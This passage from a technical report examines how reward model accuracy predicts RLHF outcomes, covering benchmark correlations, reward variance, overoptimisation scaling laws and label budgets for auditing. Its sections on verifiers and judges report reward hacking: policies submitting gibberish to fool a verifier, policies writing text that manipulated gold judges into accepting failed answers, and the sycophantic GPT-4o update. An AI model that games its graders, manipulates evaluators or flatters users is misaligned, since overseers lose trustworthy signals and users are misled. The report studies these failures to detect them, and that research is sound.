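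The reason for the lineage effect is unclear. The Llama-based reward models also had the best results of the 17 in best-of-16 sampling, where the answers came from the same model that PPO started with. These reward models could evidently recognise that model's good answers, at least on the test questions. The problem in PPO must have come from the training prompts, from answers that appeared later in training, or from something that does not affect best-of-n, such as the spacing of the scores.

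The researchers attribute the weaker results of the two Skywork-only reward models to mismatched prompts. That is plausible, but the effect of the prompts is hard to isolate because leaving out the Tulu data also removed answers from the policy's own starting model.

### Correlations from a handful of reward models

Each point in such a correlation requires a full training run, so most published figures rest on very few reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the outcome most directly, using people's votes. They used each of nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench to label answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained a separate copy of that model on each set of labels with DPO. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes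 over six days.

The ratings of the nine policies ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four were slightly below the untrained model's 1178, but the differences were within the margin of error. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. Plain pairwise accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human preferences predicted them best, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's results in its weakest categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit any category where the reward model is weak.

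A reward model's accuracy at ranking whole language models had almost no correlation with the ratings. This measure averages the reward model's judgements over thousands of answers, which hides mistakes on the individual pairs that the policy learns from.

A correlation of 0.77 over nine reward models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. It was also the highest among many combinations of metric and category, and picking the best result after the fact tends to exaggerate the correlation. The test preferences, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the benchmark's prompts and voters were unusually similar to those used in training and the final evaluation. DPO trained on a fixed set of answers from the starting model, and Frick and colleagues caution that online methods such as PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

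The evidence for personal preferences is weaker still. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of good answers, only one of which suits the particular user. Across six reward models and a policy with half a billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between test scores and downstream performance was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. The researchers call this a strong correlation, and it is higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 of two earlier personalised test sets, but with six reward models a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. They defend their rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy. Those intervals reflect the roughly 1,000 test pairs in each category and don't account for the small number of reward models.

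*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger correlations for a different kind of score. The paper examines whether a generative judge's explanation is sound, as well as its verdict. In one example, someone says a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained by this judge could learn to use bullet points instead of learning to be sympathetic.

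Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each test pair, then checked whether the judge's explanation gave the same deciding reasons. On three benchmarks, ordinary accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.22 to 0.38. The share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a sound explanation correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96.

These figures appear to rest on seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large influence. Its accuracy was about the same as that of the untuned Qwen3-14B on all three benchmarks (88.5% against 87.9% on the researchers' version of RewardBench 2, for example). But the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising, whereas the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved. Without RRM-32B, the reported scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score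 still does better on every benchmark, but by a much smaller margin. Two of the remaining six judges had also been trained to match reference explanations, so the stricter score still needs to be validated on judges developed independently of it.

On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge that relies on superficial features can be right about most test pairs because good answers often have those features. Once the policy learns to produce bad answers with those features, the judge will start to make mistakes.

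### More accurate judges, worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case in which training with the more accurate kind of judge usually produced the worse policy. Their gold judge for creative writing was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on pairs of stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its labels on further pairs of human-written stories to train two kinds of smaller judge. Reasoning judges wrote an analysis before their verdict and were trained with GRPO. Direct judges gave only the verdict and were trained to imitate the gold labels.

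At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels on held-out stories more often than the direct judges did. But when both kinds were used to train policies with online DPO, the direct judge's policy reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched settings. In the eighth, which used the smallest policy, the reasoning judge had a small and uncertain lead. The direct judges' average lead across all eight settings was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. In five of the settings, the 95% interval for their lead was entirely above zero.

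The policies trained with the reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. A developer could avoid some of that loss by stopping each run at its best checkpoint, but finding that checkpoint requires a reference other than the judge used for training.

A similar reversal appeared during the training of one reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 steps, but the step-250 checkpoint, at 79.2%, trained a better policy than the final checkpoint did. This shows that the most accurate checkpoint need not be the best choice, but one judge and one set of policy runs are too little evidence for a rule about when to stop training the judge.

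The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the experiment cannot show that reasoning itself was harmful. Like the direct judges, the gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family. The direct judges may therefore have shared some of the gold judge's quirks, which would inflate their policies' ratings. Raychev and colleagues checked the result with a larger Qwen3 model, but the check was inconclusive. The larger model preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%). No people rated the stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line, which readers might well have marked down.

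Held-out accuracy also doesn't measure which pairs the policy learns from. The training program ran the judge on each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Two judges with equal accuracy could therefore leave the policy with quite different sets of pairs to learn from.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy slowly. Suppose one reward model scores four likely answers, from worst to best, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another scores them at 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. Both have perfect accuracy. But moving probability from the worst answer to the best raises the average score ten times as much under the first model as under the second, so the first gives a much stronger training signal toward better answers.

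The relevant quantity is reward variance, which is 0.05 for the first reward model and 0.0005 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that for policy-gradient training in very small steps,

time to raise the average reward by a fixed amount ≥ constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the starting policy's scores, averaged over the training prompts. The constant depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the policy's network. In the example, the variance differs by a factor of 100, so the minimum time differs by a factor of 4.6. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the score used for training.

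The proof starts from a known property of language models. Because they turn internal values into token probabilities with the softmax function, the gradient of the average reward shrinks as the reward variance does. A small gradient at the start does not guarantee slow training, since the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too.

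Multiplying all of the second reward model's scores by ten would fix the problem in this example, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances. Rescaling helps less when a reward model separates answers well in general but gives nearly equal scores to the ones this policy produces. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the standard deviation, but this magnifies errors in the scores as much as real differences.

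Two further theorems in the same work concern the choice of reward model, using a simplified policy with a separate adjustable value for each possible answer. They show that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate one speeds up training by giving a single very good answer a far higher score than all the others. The best reward model can also differ between starting policies, because the same scores may be well spread over one policy's answers and bunched together over another's. The theorems prove that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

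The experiments used the five reward models described earlier, which were trained on different mixtures of the policy's answers and UltraFeedback answers. A sixth used the true reward with the gaps between scores compressed, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the starting policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

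The −0.28 figure should not count heavily against starting-policy accuracy. Among the five ordinary reward models, those with higher accuracy also had higher variance, which ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. Only the artificial sixth model, which ordered outputs perfectly but compressed their scores, separates the two measures. It raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did, which proves that accuracy is not sufficient, but this is little evidence of how often such scores would occur in practice.

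The results also depend on how long training runs. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall. High reward variance helps the policy change quickly, but accuracy determines whether those changes improve the true reward.

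A second experiment with four public reward models illustrates both requirements. The models scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench, and which one raised the true reward most depended on the starting policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned. Because it was inaccurate, that rise did not carry over to the true reward.

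Best-of-n does not have this problem. It returns the top-scoring answer whether the lead is 0.01 or 10, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

### Which causes on-policy accuracy would catch

Benchmark scores can fail to predict training for at least four separate reasons. On-policy accuracy would catch some of them.

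| Cause | Example | Caught at step 0? | Caught later in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched prompts | Rewritten test prompts in Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Mismatched answers | Reward models trained only on UltraFeedback in Razin and colleagues | Only for the starting policy's answers | Yes |
| Errors among top-scoring answers | Falling gold reward in Wen and colleagues | Rarely | Partly |
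| Low reward variance | The compressed true reward in Razin and colleagues | No | No |

These entries follow from the definition of on-policy accuracy. None of the studies above measured it reliably at later checkpoints and compared it with the final result. Raychev and colleagues tried to reconstruct how often their judges agreed with the gold judge on the policy's stories, but did not rely on the figures because they could not match the stored records to individual prompts and answers.

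On-policy accuracy avoids the mismatch in prompts and answers by taking both from the training run, but each measurement covers only one step. The Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments show the risk of measuring only once. They did poorly in PPO, even though their excellent best-of-16 results suggest that they would have passed a check on the starting policy's answers.

Errors among the top-scoring answers are harder to catch because few answers in a random sample score that high. Best-of-16 selection depends mostly on how the reward model orders the top sixteenth of answers, but only 1 in 256 random pairs has both answers in that group. A reward model could order all such pairs at random and lose just 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for high-scoring answers would make these errors easier to see. During training these answers become more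 common, so their errors begin to affect ordinary on-policy accuracy. If nearly all the policy's answers come to be of this kind, as in the invented example of fabricated citations, only cross-policy pairs will reveal the problem.

Accuracy measures cannot detect low reward variance, but a team can measure it without human labels by sampling several answers to each training prompt, scoring them and calculating the spread of the rescaled scores. GRPO already generates and scores such groups, so the measurement adds almost no computation to a run.

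## What happens to reward accuracy as the policy moves

The usual explanation of overoptimisation has three premises:

1. Training shifts the policy's outputs away from those the reward model learned from.
2. The reward model is less accurate on the shifted outputs.
3. The loss of accuracy makes true quality stall or fall.

The policy's shift is easy to measure, and many experiments have recorded true quality falling late in training. Evidence that the reward model loses accuracy is more limited. Most studies infer it from a falling gold reward, and the few that checked accuracy on the policy's current outputs got mixed results.

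### How far the outputs move

The strength of the KL penalty largely determines how far the policy moves from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies against the same reward model. The policies ended 3.8 nats from the starting policy with a penalty of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07 and 19.0 nats with 0.05. For comparison, picking the best of 512 summaries moves the distribution by 5.2 nats. Gao and colleagues trained mostly without a penalty and found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

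A policy can't improve without changing its outputs, so a large shift isn't a fault in itself. In the mathematics experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor, training on a judge's scores lengthened the policy's average solution from 837 to 1,056 tokens. Training another copy on the answer key lengthened the average to 1,049 tokens, so the change in length was no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge.

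### When errors begin to lower true quality

A reward model can lose accuracy without doing any harm. For the exponentially tilted policies described earlier, there is an exact condition for when harm begins. Let η = 1/β be the strength of optimisation, where β is the KL penalty. Raising η slightly changes the logarithm of an answer's probability at the rate score(y) − average score. The average true reward therefore changes at the rate

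Σ p(y) × truth(y) × [score(y) − average score] = covariance of score and truth

where p is the current policy. With several prompts, the covariance is computed for each prompt and then averaged.

True quality thus rises as long as higher-scoring answers tend to be better among the policy's current answers. It stalls when the covariance between score and quality reaches zero and falls when the covariance is negative. If score and quality are jointly normal, the covariance is positive exactly when accuracy is above 50%, so a drop in accuracy from 75% to 62% would slow improvement but not reverse it. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether quality will rise if the errors are concentrated in a few high-scoring answers. In the hypothetical example of fabricated citations, the covariance is negative from the start, when accuracy is still 99.8%.

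PPO and GRPO follow the tilted path only approximately. Still, based on the condition, a falling gold reward suggests that score and quality have become negatively related on the current outputs, but it doesn't give the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

### People compare increasingly optimised summaries

Stiennon and colleagues published the first clear demonstration in language models that reward accuracy falls as the policy moves, in September 2020. They trained a range of summarisation policies against one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, weakening the KL penalty to get stronger optimisation. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the relation reversed, and the policies that the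 reward model rated highest did worst with the labellers. The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats from its starting point.

The reward model's training data contained few such summaries. Only about 2,600 of its roughly 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats.

This experiment tested the reward model across policies by comparing its predictions with people's choices between a policy's summaries and a fixed reference set. The same project also measured accuracy within a policy, using pairs of summaries from the same policy. The table shows how often various measures agreed with a labeller before and after reinforcement learning. ROUGE automatically scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary.

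| Agreement with a labeller | Pairs from the supervised policy | Pairs from the RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The drops of 7 and 10 points for the reward models are well outside sampling error. But agreement between labellers fell by about as much, and so did agreement between labellers and ROUGE, which the policy was not trained to maximise. The RL policy's summaries may have been closer in quality and so harder to tell apart.

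A rough correction can separate label noise from reward model error. It assumes that each label matches the majority view with a fixed probability and that labellers err independently. Under these assumptions, the agreement rates between labellers imply that a label is right 82% of the time on the supervised policy's pairs and 73% of the time on the RL policy's. After correcting for this noise, the larger reward model's accuracy is 81% on the supervised policy's pairs and 77% on the RL policy's. However, the labellers' agreement rate on the RL pairs has a standard error of 5.9 points, and changing that rate by one standard error in either direction gives a corrected accuracy anywhere from 72% to 91%. The data therefore show that the reward model agreed with labellers less often on the RL pairs, but they don't establish that it had become worse at predicting the majority view.

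The final reward models had already learned from about 8,700 labelled pairs written by earlier RL policies, so a reward model without such training might have lost more accuracy. After adjusting for length, labellers still preferred about 65% of the RL policy's summaries to the human-written ones. The summaries were therefore much better even though measured accuracy was lower, which the covariance condition allows.

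### Scaling laws in KL divergence

With a gold model in place of labellers, Gao and colleagues could trace the whole rise and fall of true quality. Their paper of October 2022 fits the gold reward with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward gained = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward gained = d × (α − β × log d)

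Here β is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of the KL penalty. α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly that benefit declines.

Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β), and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If α is three times β, the peak is at a KL divergence of 55 nats, but lowering β by 10% moves it to 106 nats.

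The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same form also fits policies trained with DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. When quality was measured by win rates judged by GPT-4, this form had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fit about as well, so the data don't show that the logarithmic form is the right one.

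Gao and colleagues link the coefficients to two kinds of error. One is ordinary noise, which makes the policy gain less true quality than its score suggests. The other occurs when a pattern in the training data does not hold beyond it. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a reward model that has learned to favour length will keep rewarding it past that point. Independent normal noise, as in the simple model described earlier, cannot make the gold reward fall, so they attribute most of β to the second kind of error. They acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall. They did not report pairwise accuracy on the trained policies' answers, so the loss of accuracy is inferred from the shape of the curve.

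The experiments also show what changes the curve:

- **Larger reward models** had a smaller β, so overoptimisation set in later and the peak was higher. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size.
- **More preference data** gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost nothing. Training four times on the same data did not help, while four times as much data did.
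- **A larger policy** had less to gain from training, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and its proxy-gold gap was about the same.
- **A KL penalty** acted like stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward obtainable at a given KL divergence, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same thing with human judges, who found summaries from the two methods about equally good at equal average reward.

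True quality can also stall simply because the preference data run out of information. Aouad and colleagues model training as choosing among answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term limits how selective the policy can be. The M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model the data reveal nothing about any other answer. The bound explains why the gold reward first rises with √KL, and why moving further eventually stops helping.

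The ceiling rises slowly with more data. If p is 1, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 37%. In their best-of-n experiments, the peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. log M fitted almost equally well, at 0.990, while growth proportional to M or √M fitted badly.

### Checking a verifier during training

Mathematics allows a more direct test, because a reference answer can settle whether a solution is right. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers, which are programs or models that compare a policy's final answer with the reference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and varied the verifier. At each checkpoint, they generated new answers to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o mark them. On ordinary answers, GPT-4o's marks had agreed closely with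 human annotators' marks (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.93).

One verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for the job, rechecked answers that a rule-based program had rejected. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. During policy training, its reward matched GPT-4o's marks for about 450 iterations and then rose sharply, while GPT-4o's marks later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit outputs with no real answer, often a single symbol or long gibberish.

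The same model without fine-tuning showed no such break. The policy trained with it reached 57.3% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.6% at best for the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier and 55.0% for the policy trained with rules alone. This is some of the best evidence that losing accuracy does harm, since the starting policy, problems and training method were the same. The match isn't perfect, because the fine-tuned verifier also received a different prompt.

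Huang and colleagues then attacked the verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer. The untuned model was also easy to fool, accepting answers consisting of empty symbols 24% of the time. The researchers suggest that the policy was too weak to discover this flaw during training. If so, a verifier that looks safe with one policy could fail with a stronger one. A verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning resisted nearly all the attacks. When the researchers trained a policy with it, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks.

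Rule-based verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject correct answers in unexpected formats. This happened more often with answers from stronger models, and on the hardest dataset the rules rejected 22% of one strong model's correct answers. The verifier could therefore become less accurate as the policy improves. However, that finding comes from comparing different models, and in the training run the rule-based reward stayed close to GPT-4o's marks.

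### Outputs that fool the gold judge

A gold model can also be wrong about the new outputs, in which case measuring a reward model against it gives a false sense of safety. Liu, Yu and colleagues reported such a case in March 2026 in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, which graded answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its grades, some to grade immediately and others to reason first, and then used these judges to train policies for up to 1,200 steps.

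The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, measured as Krippendorff's alpha times 100 (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). "Distilled" judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before reinforcement learning.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
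| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High |

Static agreement did not predict these outcomes. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the policies trained with them ended with very different gold scores. Nearly all the policies eventually received close to the top score from the judge that trained them. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall in gold score but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

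The high gold scores were misleading. They had risen slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then suddenly climbed. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one such policy and found that throughout, it had stopped doing what users asked and instead produced text that led the judge to accept its failure as the correct response. The gold judge's instructions already warned against manipulative answers, and adding more specific warnings did not help.

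The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 was the judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers. The policy built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against the baseline model, while Gemini 2.5 won 85%. The policies built on the other two starting models did not do as well on this benchmark.

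On-policy accuracy measured against this gold judge could have looked reassuring just as the answers became useless. By imitating the gold judge's reasoning, the small judge probably also learned its blind spots, so outputs that wrongly scored well with the small judge scored well with the large one too. This would also help explain why Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ordering with a gold judge that did not reason. In both projects, the judges that worked most like the gold judge produced the policies that it rated highest.

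### A judge that stayed accurate

The strongest evidence that accuracy need not fall comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, in which Agnihotri and Kapoor checked 25,600 answers from a training run against an answer key. At each of 100 steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. A 26-billion-parameter judge, built by the authors' company, FuturixAI, estimated the probability that each final answer was correct.

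The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. Averaged over ten steps, this gap has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the run would have shown a widening of a few hundredths. The judge did not start to over-reward the policy, and longer answers did not receive higher rewards.

The policy's score on MATH500, an independent test of 500 competition problems, also rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%. Training on random rewards gave only 72.8%, so reinforcement learning alone did not produce the gain.

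In another version, the judge's underlying language model supplied the reward through its ordinary token probabilities. That reward was less accurate, averaging 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth, but the gap did not grow steadily either. The resulting policy scored 75.5%, which is not reliably different from 76.8%. One reason may be that the answers in 57% of the groups of eight were all correct or all incorrect, so better ranking had little opportunity to help.

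The judge's overconfidence on hard problems, described earlier, probably came from the choice of problems, not from anything the policy learned. The researchers had calibrated the judge on answers of which 36% were correct, but in the run on hard problems only 17% were. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout. A change in prompts can thus make a reward model less accurate even when the policy has not learned to exploit it.

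Agnihotri and Kapoor's counter-case may not extend to longer training, since it covers only 100 steps. The fine-tuned verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment looked fine for 450 iterations, and Liu and colleagues' policies took at least 700 steps to find their most effective strategy. Steps differ in size between projects, but stopping either experiment at step 100 would have hidden the problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used one random seed, a light KL penalty and a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. A large judge is not enough protection on its own, since Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy fooled a 120-billion-parameter model.

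Mathematics is also a favourable case because each answer is right or wrong, and a capable judge can often work out which. Essays and advice give a policy many more ways to seem good. Even though code can also be checked, only 74% of the answers the judge scored above 0.9 on fixed coding tests were correct, perhaps because it read programs without running them.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

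OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, were generally positive before release. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users. Its release process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

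The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This is a case where training on a proxy made a widely used product worse, but it doesn't clearly show that reward accuracy fell as the outputs shifted. The mix of rewards changed at the same time, and OpenAI published no measurements of reward accuracy during the run. The ratings may have overvalued agreement from the beginning. The A/B tests also measured whether users liked the answers, so they couldn't be used to detect any bias they shared with the reward.

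### Which studies measured accuracy

The table separates direct measurements on the current policy's outputs from conclusions drawn from falling quality.

| Evidence | Reference | What the researchers compared | Accuracy on current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, increasingly optimised policies | People | Predicted and actual preference for each policy over reference summaries | Measured for whole policies, not for single pairs |
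| Stiennon and colleagues, agreement rates | People | Rankings of pairs from one policy | Measured before and after training |
| Gao and colleagues | Gold model | Average proxy and gold reward | Inferred |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Average reward and share of correct answers | Gap measured at each checkpoint, ranking not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Gold judge, plus reading answers | Average grades from both judges | Inferred, and the gold judge failed |
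| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Answer key | Average reward, calibration and ranking | Measured throughout training |
| OpenAI | None published | Not applicable | Neither |

Only the agreement rates from 2020 measure on-policy accuracy as this report defines it, and they cover just two points in training. No one has yet published a curve of pairwise accuracy, based on human labels, from the start of a run to well past the peak in quality.

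### Rival explanations

A reward model that learns from bad labels will mislead the policy even if the policy's outputs never shift. But bad labels can't be the only problem, because Gao and colleagues labelled every training pair exactly as the gold model ranked it, and the gold reward still peaked and fell. Noisy labels also don't necessarily change the overall pattern. When Aouad and colleagues reversed a third of their labels, the peak gold reward still grew with roughly the square root of log M, although the fit was looser.

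Systematic mistakes in the labels are a more serious alternative explanation. If raters consistently prefer flattery, a reward model that has learned to predict their preferences will stay accurate by their labels while the policy becomes more and more flattering. Neither an audit by the same raters nor new training data from them would reveal the problem. This is a plausible explanation of the GPT-4o case. Checking the reward model on the starting policy's answers against a better reference, such as the judgments of expert reviewers with more time, could distinguish this explanation from a loss of accuracy during training.

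**Limited capacity.** A small reward model may be unable to represent what makes an answer good. In the summarisation project, doubling the reward model's size raised its validation accuracy by about 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for doubling the data. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, larger reward models only delayed overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even when the proxy and gold models had the same size and architecture. The harm from limited capacity also depends partly on the shift in the policy's outputs, since a crude rule such as "longer is better" does little damage until the policy starts writing answers for which the rule fails.

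**A gold reward that fails on new outputs.** The gold model may be the one losing accuracy. Its scores will show a false decline if they are too low for good answers of an unfamiliar kind, and they will miss a real decline if they are too high for bad ones. Liu and colleagues found scores that were too high for bad answers. Scores that are too low for good answers are harder to rule out in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because no people graded the late answers.

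But it cannot explain every fall. In 2020, people disliked the over-optimised summaries, and a person can tell without a gold model that a single symbol doesn't solve a mathematics problem. A more direct test of the causal argument would be to retrain the reward model repeatedly on fresh labels, to restore its accuracy on current outputs, and check whether true quality recovers.

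## Auditing with randomly drawn labels and what it costs

The simplest way to measure on-policy accuracy during a run is to sample the policy's current answers at random, have people rank them, and count how often the reward model ranks them the same way. Random sampling keeps the estimate unbiased whatever kind of mistakes the reward model makes. However, a usefully precise estimate takes hundreds or thousands of labels at every checkpoint, and the labels contain errors.

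### The protocol

1. Fix the schedule before training starts, with the first audit at step 0 as a baseline. Later audits can come at equal intervals of training steps or whenever the KL divergence passes preset values. KL values make different runs easier to compare, since two policies can be at very different distances from the start after the same number of steps.
2. Draw prompts at random from the training prompts, in the proportions used in training, and use each prompt once. The reward model tends to be right or wrong on several pairs from one prompt together. If those results have a correlation of 0.3, then 323 pairs with four to a prompt carry only as much information as 170 pairs from separate prompts.
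3. Sample two answers to each prompt from the current checkpoint, with the same sampling settings as in training. Keep every answer, including truncated and nonsensical ones.
4. Sample another answer from a frozen reference policy, such as the starting policy, and pair it with one of the current answers. This produces the cross-policy pairs.
5. Send the pairs to labellers in random order, without the reward scores and without any sign of which policy wrote which answer. A labeller who knows that the reward model strongly prefers one answer may defer to it, which would inflate the measured accuracy. Give a random fifth of the pairs to a second labeller, and mix in some pairs from the first audit to check whether the labellers' standards have drifted.
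6. Report within-policy and cross-policy accuracy separately, each with a 95% interval.

The cross-policy labels also measure the policy's true quality directly, through the share of prompts on which people prefer the current answer to the reference answer. Stiennon and colleagues made this comparison using human-written summaries as the reference.

### How many labels an audit needs

For an accuracy of a and a 95% interval of a ± m,

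number of labels = 1.96² × a × (1 − a) / m²

At 70% accuracy, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires 323 labels, and an interval of plus or minus 2 points requires 2,017. A team needs that many labels for each accuracy it wants to report. If it spreads 323 labels evenly over five categories of prompt, the interval for each category is about plus or minus 11 points.

Detecting a change takes more labels because both measurements are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a₁ to a₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs

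labels per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

For a fall from 75% to 70%, this gives about 1,250 labels at each checkpoint. With 323 labels per checkpoint, a team could reliably detect only falls of about 10 points or more, which is roughly the size of the fall Stiennon and colleagues measured for their smaller reward model.

Repeated audits also produce false alarms. If a team compares nine later checkpoints with the baseline and accuracy never changes, the chance of at least one "significant" difference could be as high as 37%. Dividing the 5% significance level by nine keeps that chance to at most 5% but raises the requirement to about 2,080 labels per checkpoint. The team would need fewer labels if it kept the 5% level and responded to a single alarm by labeling more pairs from that checkpoint before stopping the run.

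Giving the baseline audit more labels than the others reduces the total needed, because every later audit is compared with it. With 3,000 labels at step 0, each later checkpoint needs about 820 to detect the same 5-point fall, so ten audits, including the baseline, take 10,380 labels instead of 12,500.

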